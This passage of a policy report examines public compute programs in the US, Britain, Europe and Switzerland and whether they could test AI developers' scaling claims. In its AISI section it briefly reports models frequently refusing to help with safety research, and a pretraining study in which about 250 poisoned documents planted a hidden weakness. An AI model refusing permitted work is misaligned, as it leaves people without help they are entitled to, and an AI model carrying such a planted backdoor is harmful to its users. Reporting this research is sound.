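Most of the chips suitable for training are in federally funded machines at university supercomputing centers. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists chips of Nvidia's H100 generation at five centers, 1,360 in total. The Texas Advanced Computing Center has 608 of them in Vista, and the University of Illinois has 456 in DeltaAI. The list also includes almost 900 A100s, which are from the previous generation. NAIRR users share some of these machines with other NSF-supported researchers, so the full total is never available to the program.

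The slides list chips but give no overall speed. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 analysis by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, estimates that the first set of machines had a combined speed of 3.77 exaFLOP/s (3.77e18 operations per second), equal to about 5,000 H100s. This is the speed at half precision, which uses 16 bits for each number and is common in AI training.

Such figures depend heavily on numerical precision. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, accounted for 87.5% of CSET's total. Its usual rating is 200 petaFLOP/s (0.2 exaFLOP/s), because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic. At half precision, its figure is about 3.3 exaFLOP/s, some 16 times as much. NSF also lists up to four exaFLOPs of "AI compute" from the chipmaker Cerebras but does not state the precision, so that figure cannot be added directly to CSET's total.

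Summit was due to close in October 2024 and no longer appears on Dahan's list. Without it, CSET's total drops to about 0.5 exaFLOP/s. At the conversion rate CSET used, the 1,360 newer chips provide about 1 exaFLOP/s, and older chips add some more. By these figures, the program has replaced only part of the capacity it lost. The actual loss was smaller because NAIRR could use only a limited share of Summit's running time.

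CSET also estimated that all NAIRR awards through mid-2024 totaled 3.2e24 FLOP, assuming full utilization. That was less than the training compute of GPT-4, and NAIRR had divided it among many projects on several machines. Meta said it would buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of that year.

### Applying for an allocation

Applicants must work at an eligible organization in the United States, usually a university or nonprofit, and their project must have an AI component. Companies sometimes qualify. A few machines are restricted to US citizens. Recipients must use the allocation within 12 months and make their research products openly available. NAIRR publishes recipients' names and details of what they received.

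There are four types of allocation:

| Type | Purpose | Main limits | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-Up | Learning to use a machine and measuring how much compute a larger project needs | One resource, up to three months, capped amount | Two weeks |
| Research | Most research projects | Up to 12 months; the applicant must justify the amount | Up to three months |
| Classroom | University courses and short training | A selected set of resources | Similar to research |
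| Deep Partnership | Joint work with a company that supplies resources | Set separately for each partnership | Varies |

Guidance from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) sets the cap on Start-Up projects. Applicants for research allocations propose an amount and show how they calculated it. For scale, the program's sample classroom request is for 3,000 GPU-hours to cover the final projects of 150 students.

A research proposal runs to less than three pages. At least two reviewers read it, in rounds that take place about once a month. They consider:

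- whether it fits the program's focus areas;
- whether the team is ready to start and has relevant experience;
- whether the method is feasible;
- whether the team needs NAIRR's resources and has estimated the amount properly.

A committee then assigns successful proposals to machines and may change the amount of compute or the machine requested. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks.

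The lack of a novelty criterion should help anyone who wants to repeat a developer's experiment, but the emphasis on experience is less helpful. Dahan lists failure to show readiness for the proposed scale as a common weakness and advises teams to demonstrate experience at similar scales. Few academics can do that if a typical one has access to about four GPUs at a time.

A Start-Up allocation partly solves this problem. Dahan recommends running a series of computations of different sizes and extrapolating to the full project's needs. A team planning a scaling series could train its smallest models this way to learn how much compute the larger ones should need and whether its code works. The larger runs would begin after about seven months, counting two weeks for the first decision, three months of testing, up to three months for the second decision and three weeks of setup. That is acceptable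 for testing a general claim about scaling, but slow for a regulator who wants to know whether to believe a developer's latest announcement.

### What NAIRR is for

NSF gives NAIRR four goals: accelerating discovery with AI, training the AI workforce, expanding the use of public and private AI resources, and advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust". Checking developers' claims is not one of them. A proposal to test a scaling claim could reasonably cite the fourth goal, but reviewers would have to agree that such a test advances trust.

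Such a proposal would have fit better in early 2024. NSF said the pilot's first call for proposals gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and considered health care, the environment, education and other areas second. By January 2026, Dahan's list of focus areas mainly covered using AI for science, automation and the analysis of sensitive data. It still included interpretability, security and trust, but in the same entry as AI methods for scientific discovery.

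Two of the program's example uses come close to verification. One is benchmarking existing models "for capabilities, security, and trust". A team could use such an allocation to check a developer's benchmark scores if it had access to the model. The other is scaling up the training of AI models, which involves the same kind of work as a scaling series. Neither example includes comparing the results with a developer's published scaling curve.

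A separate NSF project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), may be more useful to testers than either. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI leads the project, which will develop fully open models for scientific research. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The institute already offers NAIRR users its Dolma training dataset, open models and training software. With materials like these, outsiders can repeat a training run without asking a company how it trained its model.

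OMAI therefore resembles the open-source alternatives that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020. It would let researchers test whether loss falls predictably for a recipe that everyone can inspect, but not whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's secret recipes behave the same way. Its budget is also for building science models, and the people running it may have little time for extra runs just to fit a curve.

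The pilot includes a smaller contribution of the same kind, a pledge of 100,000 GPU-hours to help train a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) for science. The donor also offered help with the open training software of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

### Donors whose claims need testing

According to NSF, 14 federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits have supported the NAIRR pilot. Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Voltage Park, a cloud company, donated one million hours on H100s, according to ExecutiveGov's *Voltage Park Partners with US National Science Foundation*. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered access to Claude to ten researchers working on climate change.

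These donations are small compared with the capacity of the public machines. Voltage Park's million hours would keep the 1,360 public H100s busy for only about a month. The donations matter more to NAIRR than that suggests, because the program controls only part of the time on the public machines. A tester can still run a small scaling series entirely on public chips, so AI Now Institute and Data & Society were only partly right when they predicted that the government would have to rent its computing from large technology companies.

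Donated computing is also unreliable. In January 2026, Dahan's slides listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", without giving a reason. That left Microsoft, Voltage Park, and IBM with its partners. A researcher halfway through a scaling series on one of the paused services might have had to move to different hardware or stop.

The donors have different interests in the outcome of a test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft make their own scaling claims. Nvidia's interest is broader, since it sells more chips if developers believe that more compute will keep producing better models. An honest test of any developer's scaling claim could therefore be unwelcome to Nvidia.

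NAIRR's matching committee includes a representative of every organization that provides resources, so a company could see a proposal to test its own claims. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask the program to hide their proposal from nongovernmental partners, but they give up the donated computing. A Deep Partnership would be a poor choice for someone testing a company's claims, because it involves working closely with a company on a project that interests the company.

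Access to models is harder to make independent of the developers. Testing how Claude or GPT behaves requires the developer's cooperation, and credits for such tests come from the company being examined. A donor can also choose the subject of the research, as Anthropic did in its pledge. This dependence matters less for tests of scaling, which require little querying of finished models.

A tester who is independent of companies can still depend on the government. Government Executive reports that NSF began canceling grants in April 2025 after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of the canceled grants were for research on detecting deepfakes. Similar changes in priorities could disrupt a long scaling study, especially if its results embarrassed a company with political support.

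### New programs and machines in 2026

On September 1, NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center, funded with $35 million over five years. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Bruch, the center will build a single national portal, coordinate the organizations that supply resources, and provide training and user support. The funding, an average of $7 million a year, pays for organization and services, so it adds little or no computing power. The center may help small teams that lack engineers, but it does not let them run larger experiments.

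A month earlier, NSF had announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which will bring together state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies to widen access to computing and data. NSF says the hubs are meant to speed up scientific discovery and train workers. The program probably favors many medium-sized facilities over one large cluster, which would suit small scaling series better than training runs near the frontier.

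In October, Georgia Tech opened its Nexus supercomputer to researchers nationwide, with $20 million from NSF (Georgia Tech, 2026). At least 90% of its capacity will go to outside researchers through ACCESS, an NSF program that allocates time on research computers, and Nexus will also contribute to NAIRR. ACCESS accepts applications from US-based researchers and educators in any field, at graduate-student level or above, and reviews larger requests more closely. Projects don't have to fit NAIRR's focus areas, which is an advantage for someone testing a scaling claim.

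NSF is also building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, led by the Texas center, for the largest academic projects. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $81 million for the facility's construction, about four times NSF's contribution to Nexus. The facility will serve all of science, so AI researchers will compete for it with climate modelers, physicists and many others.

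### Appropriations and legislation

NSF's budget documents do not support reports of a large increase in NAIRR's funding for fiscal 2026. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the agency's fiscal 2026 request, lists a request of $655 million for all of NSF's AI work, up from $636 million in fiscal 2024. NSF said it would continue the NAIRR pilot but gave no amount. Its April 2026 request still marked AI spending for fiscal 2026 as "TBD".

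A very large increase would also be out of proportion to what the office in charge awards. Slides by NSF (2026) show that the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which handles NAIRR and many other programs, awarded $249 million in fiscal 2025. A NAIRR budget of $400 million, for example, would have exceeded the office's total awards that year.

Congress gave NSF as a whole far more for fiscal 2026 than the president requested. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* puts the request at $3.9 billion and the enacted amount at $8.75 billion. That money covers every field of science, and the total does not show NAIRR's share.

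For fiscal 2027 the administration again proposed deep cuts. NSF requested $655 million for AI, about a third less than the $965 million in its plan for fiscal 2025. The directorate that funds computer science would lose 63% of its budget compared with that plan, and its infrastructure spending would fall by 29%. NSF named NAIRR as a key investment, so the program might fare better than other programs. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for the agency, compared with the roughly $4 billion requested, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The $7 billion would still be 20% below the previous year's level.

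NAIRR also lacks a permanent basis in law. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) in April to provide one. The bill would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year to advance AI research and develop AI skills. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and some small companies could apply. NSF could charge fees but would have to offer some access free. The bill does not authorize a specific amount of money, give NAIRR a role in verification, or set a rule on donors' conflicts of interest.

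The House version would make the program more dependent on donors. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* explains that funding would come from contributions by federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations. This arrangement is bad for verification because computing that no donor has an interest in would be scarce, and companies could reduce their contributions if the program started to test their claims. In September, MeriTalk reported that NAIRR still had no permanent status.

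Congress could address this without designing a new program. It could reserve some time on public machines for replication and keep donors out of decisions about that time. This would cost little money but leave less computing time for other research.

### The Department of Energy and CAISI

The Department of Energy (DOE) operates the government's largest supercomputers, but it has offered NAIRR users much less since Summit's departure. The only DOE machines on Dahan's list are in the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, which DOE also names among its contributions. The testbed has specialized systems from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. These are useful for studying new hardware but awkward for replicating a recipe written for Nvidia chips, since a team would have to adapt the code and show that the changes had not affected the result. CSET notes that the Groq system is designed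 to run models, not train them.

Researchers can also apply directly to the Department of Energy's computing centers at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley. Dahan cautions that eligibility for government machines outside NAIRR varies, and may depend on the research field or on having a grant from the same agency. A scaling test would need a sponsor willing to treat it as part of the department's mission. R&D World describes the 2027 budget request as protecting the department's AI work while cutting its Office of Science by $1.1 billion. More computing may therefore become available, but the administration wants it mainly for scientific discovery and national security.

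The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would be a more natural sponsor because it is the government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing their models. Little is publicly known about how much computing power CAISI has. NIST advises NAIRR on testing, evaluation and risk management but does not supply it with machines. CAISI could do much of its present work, which is testing finished models, without a large cluster, but a scaling series would require far more computing power.

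CAISI's future funding is also uncertain. NIST received about $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, according to ASME, and the administration proposed roughly $800 million for 2027. These figures cover all of NIST, so they do not show what would happen to CAISI.

Two bills could improve CAISI's access to computing. The CREATE AI Act would let federal agency employees use NAIRR if they could show that their mission required it, which should include CAISI's staff. The Future of AI Innovation Act, reintroduced in February by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would establish CAISI in law and create testbeds with the national laboratories. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) describes a center that would promote voluntary standards and testbeds that would accelerate innovation. CAISI might be able to replicate small training runs on the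 testbeds, but because the system would be voluntary, it could not make a developer hand over the training recipe.

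## Public compute and safety institutes in Britain and Europe

An official test of a scaling claim would need a large computer and a technical institute with priority access to it. Of the governments with public computing programs, Britain's comes closest to having both. The European Union has bigger machines and stronger legal powers over developers, but the machines and the powers belong to different bodies. Switzerland has a smaller program that has already lent a large part of a public supercomputer to one training project.

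### The machines at Bristol and Cambridge

Britain's counterpart to NAIRR is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free time on government-funded supercomputers. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the cost of its first stage at £250 million, while *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a government call for proposals, gives £300 million. The money paid for Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge.

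Isambard-AI, much the larger of the two, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. NAIRR can draw on about a quarter as many chips of that generation, spread over five centers. Isambard-AI's chips are all in one machine, so a single training run can use thousands of them.

*Isambard-AI* (2024), a technical description of the machine, reports speeds of over 21 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and over 250 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, on less than 5 megawatts of power. Neither figure is very useful for estimating a training run. The 8-bit figure matches Nvidia's rating for a mode that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and pretraining runs rarely use that mode. The chips have a combined peak of about 5.4 exaFLOP/s in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. If a run achieves 40% of that peak, each GPU-hour (one chip for one hour) provides about 1.4e18 FLOP.

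Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a government guide. Its successor at Cambridge, Zenith, uses AMD's MI355X chips. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the £36 million investment was meant to increase the center's power sixfold. The government's current page, *AI Research Resource*, lists Isambard-AI and Zenith but no longer mentions Dawn. Isambard-AI, at Bristol, is therefore the best choice for repeating a recipe written for Nvidia chips.

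AIRR depends less than NAIRR on the goodwill of AI developers. Its partners are public bodies, the two universities and five hardware companies (AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia), but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The plan to expand twentyfold by 2030

In January 2025, the government promised to increase AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, and it later pledged more than £1 billion to do so. Most of the new capacity is still to come, and much of it will suit running models better than training them.

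The largest project is a £750 million supercomputer. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the science department to possible hosts, divides the budget into three parts:

- £150 million for novel chips designed for inference, meaning running finished models;
- £250 million for more specialized hardware;
- £350 million for conventional hardware, the data center and related infrastructure.

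The first part of the machine should open in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029–30 financial year. The machine will then draw 20 to 30 megawatts, at least four times as much as Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, so £350 million will not buy twenty times its training capacity unless chips improve enormously. Inference hardware would help with some of the checks described earlier, such as measuring how much models gain from longer outputs, but it would be of little use for a scaling series.

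The government also plans a cloud service. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a notice to suppliers, describes a contract worth up to £250 million and lasting up to four years, with a guaranteed baseline and extra GPUs on demand. This would suit a tester who needs thousands of chips for a few weeks better than a fixed machine shared with hundreds of other projects. But, as in the United States, the company running the computers might own or partner with the developer whose claim is being tested.

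### What an outside researcher can get

AIRR has offered several ways to access its machines. The table's last column converts each award to training compute at 1.4e18 FLOP per GPU-hour.

| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and teams testing code | Up to 10,000, within 3 months | 1.4e22 FLOP |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000, within 3 months | 2.8e22 FLOP |
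| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research projects | 50,000 to 150,000, within 6 months | 7e22 to 2e23 FLOP |
| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | Projects in priority sciences | 200,000 to 1 million | 3e23 to 1.4e24 FLOP |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Projects in priority sciences | 50,000 to 1.4 million, over 6 or 12 months | 7e22 to 2e24 FLOP |
| Sovereign AI (initial round closed) | Start-ups | Up to 1 million | 1.4e24 FLOP |

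A Gateway award would provide just about enough compute to train the 10-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier. The largest open access award could cover a proper scaling series. Runs at 1e21, 1e22, 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP would take about 800,000 GPU-hours in total, nearly all of it for the last run. But the large calls open only occasionally, and between them a university team can get no more than 10,000 GPU-hours through the standing routes.

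*AI open access call* (2026), the guidance for the largest round, set aside up to 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five projects of the maximum size. It offered computing time but no money, so testers would need other funding for salaries. Academic teams paid nothing, while companies had to cover part of their project's costs.

The selection criteria only partly suit verification projects. Applicants must show previous use of GPUs and explain why the work needs a larger machine, which a team with results from a small scaling series could easily do. They must also show ambition, novelty "and/or" an opportunity that would be impossible without AIRR. A replication is not novel, but it could qualify on the last ground. The bigger obstacle is the call's subject areas, which were engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. A test of a language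 model's scaling curve would have to count as AI for scientific discovery, a category that includes new algorithms and AI-assisted research. NAIRR's goals, by contrast, include security and trust.

Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, each applicant scores up to five rival proposals from one to five stars, and anyone who fails to return the reviews on time is disqualified. The organizers group proposals so that reviewers cannot improve their own ranking by marking others down. They then sort the applications into three tiers and may use a lottery to choose within the top and middle ones. This helps replication proposals, because those that reviewers consider competent but dull will probably end up in the middle tier, where they still have a chance.

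Bigger awards usually come in stages. UKRI, the main public funder of British research, released the full amount on the Innovator route only after a team had shown that its work was feasible and scalable, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours. A scaling series suits this arrangement because its small runs come first anyway.

Start-ups have a separate route to public compute through Sovereign AI, a government unit with up to £500 million to invest. Sovereign AI's *Strategic Assets* lists "trust & assurance" as a focus area, so a company that audits AI developers might get computing time. It would also have to persuade the unit of its strategic value to Britain and its prospects for growth. Cosine, a London company that received 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model, is a more typical recipient. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, reports that the government's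 venture arm also obtained an option to join Cosine's next funding round. The state is thus acquiring a financial interest in some model developers. This would matter if a British start-up began to make scaling claims like OpenAI's, though it hardly affects tests of OpenAI's own claims.

### The 2026 evaluation

In February 2025, the government hired the consultancy London Economics to evaluate the program. Contracts Finder (2025), the public register of government contracts, lists a value of £265,224 and an end date of March 2026. The consultants were to find out whether AIRR had improved access to compute, and whether that had led to more scientific output, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. They were also to find out what had gone well or badly in setting up the program.

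The evaluation appeared in November 2026. Salmon reports that it covers the program's construction and first period of operation and draws on a user survey. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 of them. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of applying. The consultants called the speed of construction "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure.

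The finding about speed is more solid, since anybody can compare the dates with those of other public projects. The survey is weaker evidence because people who received free computing time have little reason to criticize it and can only guess what they would have done without it. The number of projects also doesn't measure their size. At 10,000 GPU-hours each, 414 projects would use less than a tenth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

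According to the evaluation, capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but demand indicators were "starting to already appear constrained by system capacity". The consultants attributed this to new groups of users, especially start-ups, and application figures support their explanation. In June 2026, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) announced that the unit had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI would provide about 48 million GPU-hours if all its chips ran continuously for a year. The government doubled the start-ups' share, which leaves less for other users until new machines arrive.

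A separate study for the government, by the consultancy Technopolis, forecasts much greater demand. Salmon reports its estimate that Britain now needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, and that national programs meet about 15% of demand. Fifteen percent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can produce in a year, so either the total is far too high or the percentage measures something other than chip time.

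The machines are also aging. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. These declines in rank are modest, but frontier developers care about how many chips they can devote to a run, and a machine of fixed size falls behind on that measure every time they expand.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization within the British government that tests advanced AI systems, often before their release. According to its website, it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many from leading AI companies. It also has over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against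 AI risks*. That is almost twice its existing annual budget.

AISI also has priority access to what it describes as more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the government's exascale program, which is for even larger supercomputers. That figure is the value of machines AISI shares with others, some not yet built, rather than money it can spend. Priority on Isambard-AI alone is still very valuable to an organization that wants to train models, and no outside researcher has anything comparable.

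AISI's published work has mainly used finished models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 by placing each in a simulated AI company and asking it to help with safety research. They found no sabotage, though two of the Anthropic models often refused to take part. The study depended on special access, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the full reasoning text of the Anthropic models. It involved no training, so it did not require a supercomputer.

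One exception is a study of attackers who plant malicious documents in training data, which AISI researchers published in October 2025 with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The team pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that about 250 of these documents were enough to create a hidden weakness in each. Another is AISI researchers' work with EleutherAI on models of about 7 billion parameters, pretrained with and without text relevant to biological weapons.

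These studies show that AISI's staff can take part in pretraining experiments, including one that compares models of different sizes. Neither study checked a developer's scaling curve, and the poisoning study was not independent of the industry because Anthropic took part. The relation between compute and capability is also missing from the institute's list of research areas, which covers cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience.

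Such work would be awkward to start as well as new. AISI says that its collaborations with companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Testers of scaling claims need this kind of access, because knowing part of a training recipe makes a replication much more informative. But companies grant the access voluntarily. An institute that published evidence against a developer's main technical claim might find it harder to get access to the next model, which it needs for its other work.

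Foreign governments can also interrupt access. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the United States ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Such a shutdown would have stopped a study of how Claude behaves, but not a scaling series run on Isambard-AI with an open recipe.

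### European and Swiss machines

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who recommend that other countries pool resources within their regions. European Union member states and several other countries already buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking.

| Facility | Chips | Money | Who can use it |
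|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 GH200s | €500 million, half from the EU and half from Germany | Researchers and companies in EuroHPC countries; German researchers through national calls |
| AI factories, 19 chosen by October 2025 | Varies: about 4,500 H100s at Barcelona, about 14,000 older A100s at Bologna | About €10 billion from 2021 to 2027, including the supercomputers | Mainly start-ups and small companies, also researchers |
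| AI gigafactories (planned) | About 100,000 each | A €20 billion fund for up to five | Companies and researchers, on terms still to be settled when the plan was announced |
| Alps, in Lugano, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200s | CHF 20 million for the Swiss AI Initiative, besides the machine itself | Researchers at Swiss institutions and their partners |

JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, is the best candidate for a large replication among the public machines in Britain and Europe. It has more than four times as many chips as Isambard-AI, and they are the same type. EuroHPC and the German partners each allocate about half of its time. EuroHPC's half is roughly 100 million GPU-hours a year, twice the entire capacity of Isambard-AI.

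An AI factory is a supercomputing center with added services for companies, such as training, data and technical support. Small firms can apply for quick access to modest amounts of computing time, or go through a fuller review for more than 50,000 GPU-hours. Academics have a separate route for AI in science, and EuroHPC's "extreme scale" calls are for the most demanding projects in any field. Reviewers judge extreme-scale proposals mainly on scientific excellence, innovation and impact. Someone who wanted to repeat a company's experiment would therefore have to convince reviewers that the result matters to science, much as in Britain.

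In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced its plan for gigafactories with around 100,000 advanced chips each, almost twenty times as many as Isambard-AI. The sites are meant for training very large models. But private investors are to provide much of the money, and they will want paying customers. Unless the EU reserves part of the capacity for public purposes, testers would have to compete for chips with companies that need them to make products.

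Switzerland, which is outside the EU, runs the Alps supercomputer through its national supercomputing center. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne, began with more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps. That is more than the total GPU-hours in Britain's 2026 open access call, though Switzerland has about an eighth of Britain's population. The initiative used a large share of its resources to train Apertus, an open language model, instead of dividing them among hundreds of small projects.

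### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. Unlike AISI, it has a legal right to information. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission. Developers must also document how much compute and time the training took, and give the office that information on request. The office's enforcement powers date from August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include supplying incorrect information.

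The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out how to estimate training compute. A developer may work from its hardware records or use the 6ND formula, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough to place most models above or below a threshold, and would also be enough for a rough scaling curve. On the invented curve used earlier, a developer that reported 1e23 FLOP but used 30% more would lower its loss by only about 0.014.

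These powers are far more useful than a supercomputer for checking how much compute a developer used, because the office can ask for the records. It could check Anthropic's claim that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, for example. But most of what the office learns is confidential, so the public might hear only that the developer had complied.

The office may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It may conduct an evaluation when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. A false statement about scaling would not by itself justify an evaluation unless it affected one of the developer's legal duties.

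The office has modest technical resources relative to its powers. It had about 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy specialists. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, mainly to test finished models for risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. The office doesn't have its own supercomputer, but EuroHPC's rules allow special access for projects of strategic importance to the EU. The Commission could therefore probably obtain machine time if it decided that a training experiment was necessary.

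### Whether anyone can have most of a machine for months

The scheduling rules on Isambard-AI allow very large jobs. *Job scheduling*, from BriCS, the Bristol center that runs the machine, lists 1,320 nodes of four chips each for general AI work, or 5,280 chips. On this main part of the machine, the rules limit how many jobs a user can run and how long each can last, but not how many chips a job can use. No job can run for more than 24 hours, so a longer training run must save its state, stop and rejoin the queue. This is inconvenient but doesn't prevent long training runs, since large runs save checkpoints regularly anyway.

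The barrier is the size of the award and how quickly a project may use it. The maximum open access award of 1.4 million GPU-hours would occupy all of Isambard-AI for less than 11 days, while a run of 1e26 FLOP would need the whole machine for about a year and a half. BriCS also expects teams to use their time evenly, and its *Resource Management Model* explains that using a year's allocation in a single month "would not be fair to other users". Spread over six months, the largest award would provide about 320 chips at a time, or 6% of the machine.

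These rules are reasonable for a shared facility. They allow a scaling series, because a team can spread out its runs, but they rule out a frontier run. NAIRR is stricter in practice because it controls only part of the time on smaller machines. EuroHPC's largest awards are also shares of a machine that many other projects use at the same time.

Switzerland has gone furthest. The Apertus team used up to 4,096 of the Alps supercomputer's chips at once, a little under 40% of the machine, in a training run that lasted months. The team got this access because the institutions behind the machine had decided to make an open model a national project, not through an ordinary competition for computing time.

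Britain could make a similar decision. The terms of the open access call let the government pause other users' access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". Together with AISI's priority, this would allow the institute to use most of Isambard-AI for months if ministers agreed. The Bristol center set the 24-hour limit and the rule on even use itself, and can change both. Ministers would have to be willing to stop hundreds of scientific and commercial projects to check a company's claim. They had also just promised start-ups twice as much compute, and would have to explain why it was no longer available.

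## What a frontier-scale run costs and what public budgets can buy

The number of operations in the run and the speed of the chips determine whether most of a national supercomputer would be enough to test a frontier claim. Uncertainty about chip utilization and prices can change the estimate by a factor of two.

### From FLOP to dollars

The conversion has four steps.

1. **Training compute.** The 6 in C ≈ 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for them N counts only the active ones.
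2. **Useful speed.** An H100 has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, the useful speed is 4e14 FLOP/s.
3. **GPU-hours.** An hour has 3,600 seconds, so each GPU-hour provides about 1.44e18 FLOP.
4. **Dollars.** The cost is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the price of one, here $2.

A run of 1e26 FLOP therefore takes about 69 million GPU-hours and costs roughly $140 million. The example models in the table use 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb.

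| Training compute | Example model | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | H100s needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | 91 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens | 690,000 | $1.4 million | 320 |
| 1e25 FLOP | 290 billion parameters, 5.8 trillion tokens | 6.9 million | $14 million | 3,200 |
| 1e26 FLOP | 910 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 69 million | $140 million | 32,000 |
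| 1e27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion parameters, 58 trillion tokens | 690 million | $1.4 billion | 320,000 |

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model provides a check on the assumed utilization. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists. At 40% utilization, the run should have taken 26 million H100-hours. Meta reported about 31 million, which implies about 34% utilization.

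A less experienced team could use its chips much less efficiently. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) timed the training of models with up to 7 billion parameters on one to eight GPUs. With default software settings, training was about six times slower than the chips' specifications suggested. Better settings made it 4.3 times faster on average. A public program that provides chips but no engineers might therefore use several times as many GPU-hours as the experiment requires.

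The price of $2 an hour is about right for a large customer in 2024, but probably low for late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that one-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, and it estimates that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. A 30% rise from $2 would bring the cost of 1e26 FLOP to about $180 million.

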